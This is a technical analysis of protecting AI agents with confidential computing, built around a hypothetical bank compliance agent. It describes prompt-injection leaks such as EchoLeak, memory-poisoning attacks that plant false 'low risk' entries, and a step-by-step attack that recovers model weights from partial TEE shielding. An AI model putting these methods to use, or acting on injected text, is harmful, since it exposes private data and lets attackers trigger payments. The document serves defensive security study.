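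The leak would have worked even if all of Copilot had run inside a TEE. The email arrives through the normal mail system, and Copilot has permission to read both the email and the files. The attack doesn't change the approved software, so attestation succeeds. The answer then leaves the TEE over an encrypted channel to the right employee, whose own computer sends the secret out. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak at the start of their survey as evidence that attacks on agents are real. It is good evidence of that, but because no infrastructure operator did anything wrong, it is a poor argument for confidential computing.

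Such a leak can also be hard to notice. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the stolen data left OpenAI's servers directly, so a customer's network monitoring could miss it. A TEE would also shut out monitoring tools on the host.

### How often current models fail

AI developers now train models to ignore planted instructions, and the models have become much better at it. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about 99.95% of direct attacks and 96.23% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. By October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security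 company Gray Swan.

GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate is only 2.87%, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 24 attempts would give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50).

Real attempts are not independent, and their success depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would make at least one success in 200 almost certain, so some cases must have been much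 harder to attack than others.

These percentages come from tests the developers designed and do not measure the probability of a breach at a real company. Even so, they show too much risk for the bank to rely on a model's resistance alone to protect its payments.

### Tracking where text came from

A simple defence is to put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this among other measures, but it works only if the model follows that instruction. A stricter option is to exclude outsiders' emails from the model's input when it answers questions about internal files. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but the compliance agent would be of little use if it could not compare a customer's invoice with the bank's records.

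*Information-flow control* lets the agent read private and untrusted text but limits what it can do afterwards. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels every piece of text with whether its source is trusted and whether its contents are private. When the agent combines texts, the result takes the stricter value for each part of the label. An answer based on a private bank record and an untrusted invoice is therefore both private and untrusted.

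The developer also sets a limit, P(t), for each tool call t. If l is the combined label of the text behind the call, the call can run only if

l ⊑ P(t)

which means that l is no more restrictive than the limit allows. The bank could require trusted input for releasing a payment. If the launderer's invoice influenced the decision to release one, the software would stop the call and ask a compliance officer to approve it.

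Everything in the context window could influence the next step, so after a single outside email, every later call would count as untrusted, and the officer would soon be approving requests without reading them. RTBAS therefore uses a *screener* to pick out the passages that matter for the next step. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that estimates how strongly each passage affects the output. RTBAS combines the labels of the chosen passages and hides from the main model any text with a more restrictive label than the combined one.

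Because of this hiding step, the system stays secure even if the screener is wrong. If the screener wrongly leaves out the invoice, either the model never sees it, or another untrusted passage has already made the whole step untrusted. In both cases, the invoice cannot trigger a payment without approval, although the agent may fail at its task because it lacks necessary information.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. RTBAS blocked every attack that broke the policy. It reduced the share of tasks completed by about 1 to 3% under attack and by 7.4 to 10% when there was no attack. In one group of tasks, where agents often had to act on what they read on outside websites, the completion rate dropped to 33% with one screener and 22% with the other. RTBAS also roughly doubled the time and price per task.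 Suspicious calls were rejected automatically in these tests, so agents would probably complete more tasks if a person were available to approve those calls.

The guarantee depends on accurate labels and a complete policy. In one test, RTBAS did not track the malicious text because it was in a passage the user had written, which was therefore labelled as trusted. The policy also covers only tool calls. In EchoLeak, the secret leaked through an image that the employee's software loaded, so RTBAS would have missed it unless the developers had treated displaying an image as a tool call.

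### Running the defences inside a TEE

Information-flow control works without special hardware, but the operator of an ordinary rented machine can tamper with it, as with any software defence. A bribed administrator could change the limit on releasing payments, wait for the launderer's invoice to trigger a payment and then change the limit back, and the bank might never find out.

In a TEE, a version with a weaker policy would fail attestation and never receive the payments credential, provided the measurement covers the policy as well as the program. The labels need protection too, because an administrator who controls the mail server could mark the launderer's invoice as internal mail. The code in the TEE should therefore assign the labels itself, using evidence the operator cannot forge, such as the sender's digital signature.

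If the screener is a commercial model run by another company, the TEE protects the request to that model but not the model itself, and the other company receives the text. The neural-network version instead takes its measurements from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model that could run in the same TEE as the agent. In either case, the operator can cut off the screener's network connection or processor time, so the agent has to stop whenever the screener does not respond.

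## Planning: running the model where the operator cannot see it

A small screening model can run inside the agent's TEE on an ordinary processor. The planning model is usually far larger and needs GPUs, so protecting it means extending the TEE to the GPUs as well.

If the bank stops sending prompts to a commercial provider and instead runs the compliance agent's model on rented GPUs, the operator of those machines could try to copy the weights. The owner may have spent tens of millions of dollars training them, and a launderer with a copy could take as long as needed to search for documents that fool the model. The system prompt is also worth stealing, because it may state the amount above which the agent reports a transfer. The model's working context holds the case files it is reading and the intermediate values it has computed from them, which a server may save for later use. The bank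 also needs to know that the intended model is running. An operator could substitute a cheaper model, or one altered to clear certain companies, and most of the answers would look normal.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) describes three parties that don't trust one another. The model's owner fears that the machine's operator will steal the weights, the operator fears malicious code from its customers, and the customer whose data the model reads trusts neither of them. NVIDIA's design releases the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation succeeds. If the measured software also checks the weights' hash, the bank knows which model is answering. But the model's owner also has to approve everything else in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), because software that allowed remote logins would let the bank's own administrators copy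 the decrypted weights.

### How a confidential GPU works

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of its confidential computing design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and watching an H100 start up and run. They used patents and inference to fill some gaps.

1. **The GPU boots.** Small processors on the GPU check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
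2. **The CVM and the GPU agree on keys.** The GPU driver inside the CVM negotiates a master secret with the GPU. From this secret, the two sides derive 44 separate keys for different engines, directions and levels of privilege.
3. **The GPU shuts out the host.** A host can normally read and write a GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the CPU. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks access to most registers and to a protected region that makes up most of the GPU's memory.
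4. **The CVM attests the GPU.** The GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip. A verifier in the CVM compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates. If everything agrees, the CVM can declare the GPU ready for work.
5. **The prompt crosses the bus.** The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the prompt and leaves the ciphertext in a *staging buffer*, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region.
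6. **The model runs.** The GPU computes on plaintext at full speed and returns the answer by the same route, encrypted with a different key. Both sides advance a counter with every message, so an old ciphertext replayed by the host fails the check.
7. **The GPU erases its memory.** It deletes the keys and wipes the protected region before the memory becomes visible to the host again.

Step 4 satisfies only the CVM, but the bank needs evidence about both devices. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), the company's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. This check typically runs once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The whole chain fails if attackers can forge the GPU's report.

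### What the hardware encrypts and what it only blocks

"Confidential GPU" suggests that everything on the GPU is encrypted, but several parts of the system rely on access control alone.

| Where the data are | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Contents of transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Headers and queue pointers of driver commands | Plaintext | Untested by Gu and colleagues |
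| The GPU's own memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Plaintext | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, wrote that they would, but had no access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report that GPU memory stays in plaintext. Their company, Tinfoil, runs models on both generations, so the table uses their finding. For the bank, the difference matters only against a physical attacker. The memory sits inside the GPU's package, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe it, probably destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

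Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those registers do. The plaintext headers are a more definite weakness, because a malicious host can use them to infer some of the driver's commands. The host may also be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing the queue pointers, though it cannot rewrite their contents.

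Weights and prompts reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for GPU programs, much of which is closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but could not verify how it protects each kind of data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to its CVM. The software's decryption functions processed 8.44 gibibytes during the copy, so most of the data evidently crossed the bus encrypted. The test does not cover the smaller structures that launch and control each computation.

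When a model is split across several Hopper GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results in plaintext because NVIDIA judged encrypting the links between them too slow. Anyone able to tap those links could read or alter the results. Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting the links.

A direct connection between CPU and GPU would remove the staging buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the TDISP standard admits a GPU to the CVM's trust boundary. The GPU can then read and write the CVM's private memory, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the bus. Programmers would no longer have to decide which structures to encrypt and risk missing some. However, a compromised GPU could access the CVM's memory directly.

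Both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid still found no working support on their combination of an Intel Xeon 6 and B200 GPUs.

### The cost for smaller models

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters under SGX and TDX, on servers with two Intel Xeon processors each. When the model fitted on one processor, SGX added 4.8 to 6.2% overhead and TDX added 5.5 to 10.7%, compared with the bare machine. These ranges cover throughput, measured with six requests at a time, and the delay between tokens, measured with one request. About half of TDX's overhead came from the virtual machine itself, which most cloud customers already use.

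Overhead was much higher when a model needed both processors, as the 70-billion-parameter version did. TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the hardware encrypts traffic between the processors and partly because the drivers placed data in the wrong processor's memory. SGX's reached 230%.

On a rented H100, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.5% of its throughput in confidential mode with small batches and short inputs, and 4.4% with large ones. The GPU was much faster than the CPU but not always cheaper. At Google's 2025 prices, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the TDX machine when few requests arrived together, and about the same at a batch size of 128. A bank could therefore reasonably keep a small screening model on a CPU.

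### Larger models and several GPUs

The arithmetic on a confidential GPU runs at almost normal speed. Most of the delay comes from giving the GPU instructions. A CPU normally sends the GPU a separate command for each small computation, and on a B200 Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. To a good approximation,

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

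where one step produces the next token for every request in the batch. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step used about 185 commands, so the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time. The measured step went from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, recording the whole sequence cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

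Copying each new token from the GPU to the CPU causes another delay. The CPU normally prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it may have to wait for the copy to finish. Newer versions of some model-serving programs move the copy to a separate thread so that the main thread can continue.

These details explain why measurements from 2026 vary so much.

| Source | GPUs | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
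|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 system | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0 to 7.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, serving software as shipped | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Usually about 1% of throughput, 6.5% at worst |
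| Verma and Drean | B300s and H200s | Gemma 4, 31 billion, and Kimi K2.6 | 1% to over 100% more delay between tokens |

All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own results average about 95% with inputs of 1,024 tokens and 97% with inputs of 8,192. Verma and Drean, who report bad cases more openly, measured the largest delays when vLLM, a popular serving program that was not adapted to confidential mode, handled few requests at once. A bank that rents GPUs for a single compliance agent could easily have the same setup and light load.

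None of the tests ran an agent, and the overhead for agents may be higher than the headline figures. An agent often reads a long history and then writes only a short tool call. When Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with 1,024-token inputs, confidential mode added 14.4% overhead for 256-token outputs and 1.1% for 2,048-token outputs. Reading the input requires heavy encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and a longer output spreads that overhead over more tokens.

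The overhead also depends on how the server divides the model among GPUs. Under *tensor parallelism*, several GPUs split the work of each layer and exchange partial results each time. MiniMax-M2.7 ran this way on four GPUs, and with outputs kept at 256 tokens, its overhead rose from 9.0% for inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model did not use tensor parallelism in its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and its overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. These are different models, but the traffic between GPUs explains the trend, which favours avoiding tensor parallelism in the attention layers for agents with long histories.

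Spreading a model across separate servers is harder. Confidential mode on this hardware prevents a network card from reading GPU memory directly, so data must pass through both CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay.

### Keeping only part of the model in the TEE

Many devices have no confidential GPU. A company that puts its model on a customer's phone or office server may have only a small TEE on the CPU and a fast accelerator that the customer controls. *Partial shielding* keeps the sensitive part of the model in the TEE and sends most of the arithmetic to the accelerator.

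It is difficult to decide which part of a model is sensitive because developers often build private models from public ones, so an attacker who has the public version can already guess much of what the TEE conceals. *TEESlice* (2024) tests a partitioning scheme against such attackers. The ideal is black-box protection, in which an attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Attackers who tried to copy models protected by TEESlice reached 1.32 times the accuracy they achieved against a black box, compared with 3.85 times for the best of five earlier schemes. Attempts to tell whether a particular record was in the training data did about as well as random guessing. The copying tests used image classifiers such as ResNet18, which are far smaller than modern language models, so the results are weak evidence of whether the scheme would protect an agent's planner.

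Other designs put the whole model on the untrusted accelerator in scrambled form. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE holds a secret permutation, ρ, that records how the rows of a weight matrix W have changed places. The accelerator has only the shuffled matrix, ρᵀW. To use it, the TEE takes an intermediate result a, adds random noise m, shuffles the sum and sends it out. The accelerator multiplies:

(a + m)ρ · ρᵀW = aW + mW

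The TEE then subtracts mW to get the correct answer, aW. The noise prevents the accelerator's owner from working out ρ by comparing what goes into the TEE with what comes out.

But computing mW for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication that the TEE wanted to avoid. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, timed this on an SGX server with Llama 3's 8-billion model. With fresh noise, the first token took 187 seconds to appear. A shortcut brought this down to 3.6 seconds. At start-up, the TEE prepares a small set of K secret noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and multiplies each by W. For each request, it mixes them in new random proportions:

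m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

It can then get mW by mixing the stored products in the same proportions, with no large multiplication.

### Why reused noise fails

Each m looks random, but all of them are linear combinations of the same K vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, m has 14,336 entries. If K is 10, all the noise the TEE produces lies in a 10-dimensional subspace. Saini and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the accelerator can find this subspace and cancel the noise.

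1. The attacker passes the TEE a vector of zeros in place of a genuine intermediate result. The TEE adds noise and shuffles as usual, so its output is pure shuffled noise, mρ.
2. After 11 or 12 such queries, the attacker has enough samples to describe the whole slice. Standard linear algebra gives a matrix Q whose columns span it.
3. The attacker builds a filter, C = I − QQᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C turns anything in the slice into zero, including noise that the TEE has not generated yet.
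4. The attacker sends a vector with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere. After filtering, the output matches a single column of C, and the number of that column is the place to which ρ moved the first entry.
5. Repeating step 4 for every position reveals all of ρ, which unscrambles W. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

Recovering one layer's secrets from the 8-billion-parameter model took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. Saini and colleagues report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They attacked simulations of the protocols and assumed the TEE was flawless, so better hardware security would not stop the attack.

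Choosing a random subset of the noise vectors for each request doesn't help either, because every mixture still lies in the same subspace. Using more noise vectors (a larger K) only makes the attacker need more queries, and a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most 56 per layer. Fresh noise would stop the attack, but the computation would take 37 to 55 times as long.

Saini and colleagues broke a different protection in two other designs, Soter and TSQP. The TEE in these designs hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs to catch an accelerator that returns false results. The test inputs are also mixtures of a small fixed set, so an attacker who watches enough traffic can pick them out, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. If a compliance agent relied on such a check, the machine's owner could alter the model's assessment of a customer while passing every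 test.

The attacks depend on the fixed set of secrets, so they do not work against a partitioned design that generates fresh randomness for each request. They also do not apply to a model that runs entirely inside a CVM and a confidential GPU. The bank can rent that hardware and has little reason to accept the risks of partial shielding, but a company that distributes its model to customers' phones does not have that option.

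### The comparison with cryptography

Fully homomorphic encryption would let the bank use an untrusted GPU without relying on a TEE, but it requires too much computation and data to be practical for a planning model. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that it multiplies computing time and data size by up to 10,000, and cite systems that need minutes to classify one small image. The lowest estimate from Forough and colleagues is a hundredfold slowdown, whereas in the worst confidential GPU result in the table, the delay between tokens slightly more than doubled.

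Homomorphic encryption alone also does not prove that the operator ran the right computation. A dishonest operator could apply a different model to the encrypted case file, and the bank would decrypt a wrong answer without knowing it. Multi-party computation keeps data private only if the parties do not pool their shares, so the bank would have to find operators it trusted not to collude. The main advantage of these cryptographic methods is that a flaw in NVIDIA's or Intel's chips would not expose the data. That protection might justify a long wait for a short calculation on very sensitive records.

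## Memory: protecting what the agent keeps

A confidential GPU protects a case file while the model reads it. But the compliance agent also keeps much of what it reads, mostly on disks that the cloud provider runs. An attacker can copy this stored material, add false entries to it or replace it with an older version. Encryption inside a TEE defends well against copying, but it does not stop false entries that arrive through the agent's ordinary input, and it cannot detect an older version without help from outside the machine.

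### Where an agent's memory sits

The *key-value cache* holds the intermediate values a model has computed from its context, so the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache is in effect a second, numerical copy of the working context.

| Memory | What it holds for the compliance agent | Where it usually sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context and key-value cache | The case under review and the model's intermediate values for it | The text in main memory; the cache in GPU memory, with overflow to main memory or disk | Minutes to hours |
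| Session history | Earlier conversations, tool calls and decisions | A database or log files on disk | Months or years |
| Vector store | Passages from past cases, each with a numerical summary of its meaning | A database server, often a separate cloud service | Until someone deletes it |
| Fine-tuned adapters | Patterns learned from hundreds of past cases | A file on disk, copied to GPU memory when the model runs | Until the next training run |

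A confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU protects the working context and the cache, as long as the server encrypts any overflow. It protects the other kinds of memory only while the agent is using them. Large services most commonly keep the documents, the search index and the models all in the provider's cloud, according to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026).

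### LeftoverLocals

Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratch area called local memory. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) reported in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear this area between programs. Another user of the same machine could read what the last program had left there, including a model's working data, with fewer than ten lines of GPU code and usually no special privileges.

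On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the 84 compute units have 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes in total. An attacker could copy all of it each time the GPU ran a program. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this came to about 181 megabytes per query. The attack then had three steps:

1. The attacker collects about 80 megabytes of leaked weights, which is enough to identify the model if it is a public one, and downloads a copy.
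2. The attacker watches for the model's last layer, which multiplies a large weight matrix by a vector of only 4 kilobytes. The whole vector fits in local memory, so the attacker gets all of it.
3. The attacker multiplies the stolen vector by the downloaded weights, which gives the next token of the answer.

Repeating the last two steps reproduced the victim's answers with a few words missing, repeated or substituted. The attack also worked between Docker containers. For the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced part of the victim's software with their own matrix routine, which kept the vector in local memory. They say a more complicated attack would work without this change.

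Researchers found the flaw on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still looking into mitigations.

The LeftoverLocals demonstration recovered the model's answers but not the user's prompts, and the attack did not read the GPU's global memory, where the key-value cache sits. Forough and colleagues inaccurately describe it as a leak of the cache that exposed full conversations. Wiping the cache would not have stopped the attack. LeftoverLocals is also weak evidence that the bank is at risk, since the bank rents NVIDIA hardware. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in the way the attack requires, though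 they could not confirm this.

### Embeddings reveal their source text

A vector store finds passages by comparing their *embeddings*. An encoder model Φ turns each passage c into an embedding e = Φ(c), a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search works only if e preserves much of what the passage is about, so someone who steals e can use it to learn about the passage.

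Suppose the bank encrypts the text of its old cases but leaves the embeddings readable so the database can search them. Many encoders are public, so the cloud administrator can embed a guess, such as "this company is under investigation for sanctions evasion", and look for a close match. The administrator can also embed millions of ordinary passages and use them to train a model that reconstructs text from embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reconstruction *embedding inversion*. The bank should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the files.

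Scrambling the embeddings in a way that keeps them searchable is a tempting shortcut. If R is a secret rotation, the database can store Re in place of e and receive Rq in place of the query q. The similarity scores do not change:

(Rq) · (Re) = q · e

But a rotation is linear, so anyone with enough matched pairs of e and Re can solve for R. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested several published schemes of this general kind, including some that add noise or extra dimensions, and found that an attacker with a few hundred matched pairs could recover the original embeddings.

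The provider does not normally have such pairs, so Nouyep and colleagues assume that it colludes with a user who can supply them. For example, a launderer could send the bank a few hundred letters while a bribed administrator notes which new vectors appear after each one. If the database runs inside a TEE, it can search the plain embeddings while the administrator gets only ciphertext.

### False entries from permitted sources

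The launderer can also write to the agent's memory. Suppose a company's letter states that the compliance office has classed the company as low risk and exempted it from review. At the end of the session, the agent's software summarises what happened and stores "low risk, no review needed" under the company's name, without recording that the claim came from the company's own letter. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the entry and releases a transfer.

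In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of attack works. They ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using five memory systems. They added malicious text to only one tool result, in the first task. Every later task started with an empty context window, so the text could influence it only through memory.

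| Condition | Runs in which at least one later task carried out the attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Plain malicious text, tasks of one type | 15–46%, depending on the memory system |
| Text optimised against the memory system, tasks of one type | 30–71% |
| Optimised text, mixed tasks, about 48 earlier harmless sessions in memory | 0–45% |

A second model optimised the text by rewriting it repeatedly after trial runs, using a description of the memory system. An attacker who did not know which system the bank used would probably do worse. The harmless history made the attack less effective because the system had many other entries to retrieve instead of the malicious one. Even the most vulnerable system in that test carried out the attacker's goal in only about 5% of later tasks, but a single released payment could be enough for an attack on the bank to succeed.

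Whether a planted entry is retrieved depends heavily on its relevance to the later task. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a separate memory manager retrieved planted entries for 90–95% of closely related questions but only 3–8% of distant ones. This helps the launderer, who cares only about questions about one company.

Deleting the original false entry may not end the attack. When an agent acts on the entry, its software records that session too, which creates new entries with the same content. When the malicious text was optimised, Yang and colleagues found these new entries in 37–63% of the sessions in which the agent retrieved malicious content.

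Encryption does not keep out the false entry from the launderer's letter because the letter arrives through the agent's normal input. The approved software writes the entry to memory, encrypts it with the correct key and later decrypts it unchanged. Encryption with an integrity check does stop a cloud administrator from poisoning the memory by forging an entry directly in the database.

A better defence is to store each entry with a record of its sources. An information-flow rule like the one in RTBAS could then block the payment weeks later, provided the letter's "untrusted" label survives every summary and merge.

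### Restoring yesterday's memory

An administrator who cannot read or forge the agent's memory can still restore an old copy of it, which is called a *rollback*. Suppose the agent's memory states that a branch manager may approve the release of frozen transfers. The bank withdraws this permission on Tuesday morning, after learning that the manager has ties to the launderer. On Tuesday night, the administrator restarts the virtual machine from Monday's copy of the encrypted disk.

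The approved software starts, so the verifier accepts its attestation and the bank's key server releases the disk key. Monday's data decrypt correctly and pass their integrity check because the agent itself wrote them. The agent then accepts the manager's approval because its memory does not include Tuesday's change.

A *monotonic counter*, which can go up but never down, can reveal the switch. After each change, the software hashes the stored blocks, hashes those hashes together, and continues until a single root hash, r, covers the whole memory. It saves this root with the current counter value, c, and an authentication tag that only someone with the secret key k can compute:

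record = (c, r, MACₖ(c, r))

In the bank's case, the check works as follows:

1. On Monday evening, the counter stands at 41, and so does the record on the disk.
2. On Tuesday morning, the agent saves the memory without the permission, labels it 42 and advances the counter to 42. Only then does it confirm the change to the bank.
3. On Tuesday night, the administrator restores Monday's disk.
4. The software recomputes the root hash and checks the tag. Both are correct.
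5. The software reads the counter, which says 42, while the record says 41. It refuses to load the memory and alerts the bank.

The counter has to be somewhere the administrator can't reset it. If it is a file on the same disk, or a virtual device that the hypervisor provides, the administrator can restore an old copy of it together with the old memory. The counter's replies also travel over the operator's network, so each one needs a signature and a fresh nonce, or the administrator could replay Monday's "41". Nobody else should be able to advance the counter, because doing so would make the genuine memory look out of date and lock the bank out.

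If the machine crashes after saving a memory labelled 42 but before advancing the counter, the agent restarts from 41 and may later save a different memory, also labelled 42. A counter service that stores the root hash along with the number can tell the two apart. The bank's key server would be a sensible place to run this service, since it is already outside the cloud and takes part in every restart.

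*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for personal assistants, puts the counter on the user's device. Its TEE rejects any request whose counter value is not higher than the last one accepted. The design treats all of a user's devices as one client but does not specify how they would share a counter, a problem that a bank with many compliance officers would have to solve. Opal also keeps some of its state in protected memory and saves it to disk only from time to time, so a crash can lose recent updates. Because the operator can cause a crash, a bank using this design would want to save the state immediately after revoking a permission.

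A counter detects an old copy but cannot bring back the new one if the administrator has destroyed it. It also does not protect against an attacker with physical access who replays the contents of the memory chips while the machine is running. The bank can protect permissions more simply by keeping them in its own payments system, where restoring an old copy of the agent's memory does not change them.

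### MemTrust

*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, January 2026) puts a complete memory service inside a TEE. The prototype runs in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and lets several agents share one user's memory. It uses three existing databases: Qdrant for embeddings, SurrealDB for relationships between people, projects and other entities, and SQLite for metadata and older memories.

| Layer | Job | Main protection | Reported cost |
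|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps the three databases | Encrypts data before they go to disk | 15–20% of throughput for random access, under 8% for sequential |
| Extraction and update | Turns incoming text into memories | Ends the encrypted connection inside the TEE; adds dummy updates | Models run 20–30% slower on a CPU, 5–15% slower with an H100 |
| Learning and evolution | Summarises and forgets | Deletes a memory by destroying its key; rewrites the whole database to hide which one | About 12% more background CPU work |
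| Retrieval | Finds relevant memories | Fetches decoys along with the real data | 2 to 3 times the memory bandwidth |
| Governance | Applies access rules and keeps a log | Includes the rules in the measurement; links log entries by hashes | Under a millisecond per rule check; 150–250 milliseconds per new connection |

The virtual machine has two privilege levels. A small Rust program of about 4,500 lines holds the master keys at the higher level, and the databases and Python code run at the lower one. An attacker who exploits a bug in the Python code should therefore not get the master keys, but could still read the memories the code is processing.

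The host cannot see the memories, the embeddings or the keys. MemTrust also uses decoys to hide which memories the agent looks up, but they give no firm guarantee. If the agent returns to the same case every day and the decoys change, the group of records that keeps recurring is probably the real one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of disk access could reveal how much data is in use, and that long observation of network traffic might distinguish a lookup from background maintenance.

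The paper's main result is an overhead of less than 20%. This cannot include full protection of retrieval, because the paper also reports that adding one decoy search to each real one doubles the processor work and halves the number of queries the system can answer. The evaluation mostly gives ranges for individual components, without the detailed results needed to check the overall figure.

Rollback protection exists only as a design. The root hash is supposed to be kept in secure non-volatile memory or a protected counter service, but Zhou and colleagues do not say who would run that service, and they report no test in which the host restores an old disk. Deletion also depends on this protection, because an administrator who could restore an old copy of the key store would also restore the key to a "deleted" memory.

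The prototype also has a practical weakness because it ties the encrypted vector files to one particular processor. The bank would need a separate recovery key to move the agent to another machine. Zhou and colleagues leave recovery through a cloud provider's key-storage hardware to future work.

### Are vector stores still unprotected?

Forough and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that vector stores were "currently unprotected in all deployed CC [confidential computing] frameworks". They also called a TEE-backed store that checks attestation before each retrieval a "currently unrealized combination". MemTrust had come close to that combination four months earlier, with a vector database inside a TEE and access tokens tied to an attested session. It is weaker evidence against the claim about deployed frameworks, because it is a prototype.

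The claim is still too broad to guide the bank. A confidential virtual machine can run an ordinary vector database without changes, so the bank could protect a modest archive today by running the database in such a machine and encrypting its disk. The bank would also have to add its own rollback protection.

Large archives are harder to protect. When the data don't fit in protected memory, the database has to fetch encrypted blocks from disk, and the operator can see which ones. Kaviani and colleagues consider this nearly as revealing as the query itself. For example, an administrator who noted which blocks the agent wrote when a company's letter arrived could later see the agent fetch them and warn the launderer that the bank had reopened the case.

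Opal prevents this with *oblivious RAM*, a cryptographic technique that reads and rewrites a fixed number of encrypted blocks for every access, whichever block the agent needs. The work per access grows with the logarithm of the archive's size. The technique normally rules out searches that move from one record to the next, because the number of steps would reveal something about the question. Opal therefore keeps a compact index of people, dates, projects and sources inside the TEE, narrows the search there, and then makes one fixed-size request for embeddings and another for text. The operator can still tell whether the agent is storing something or looking something up.

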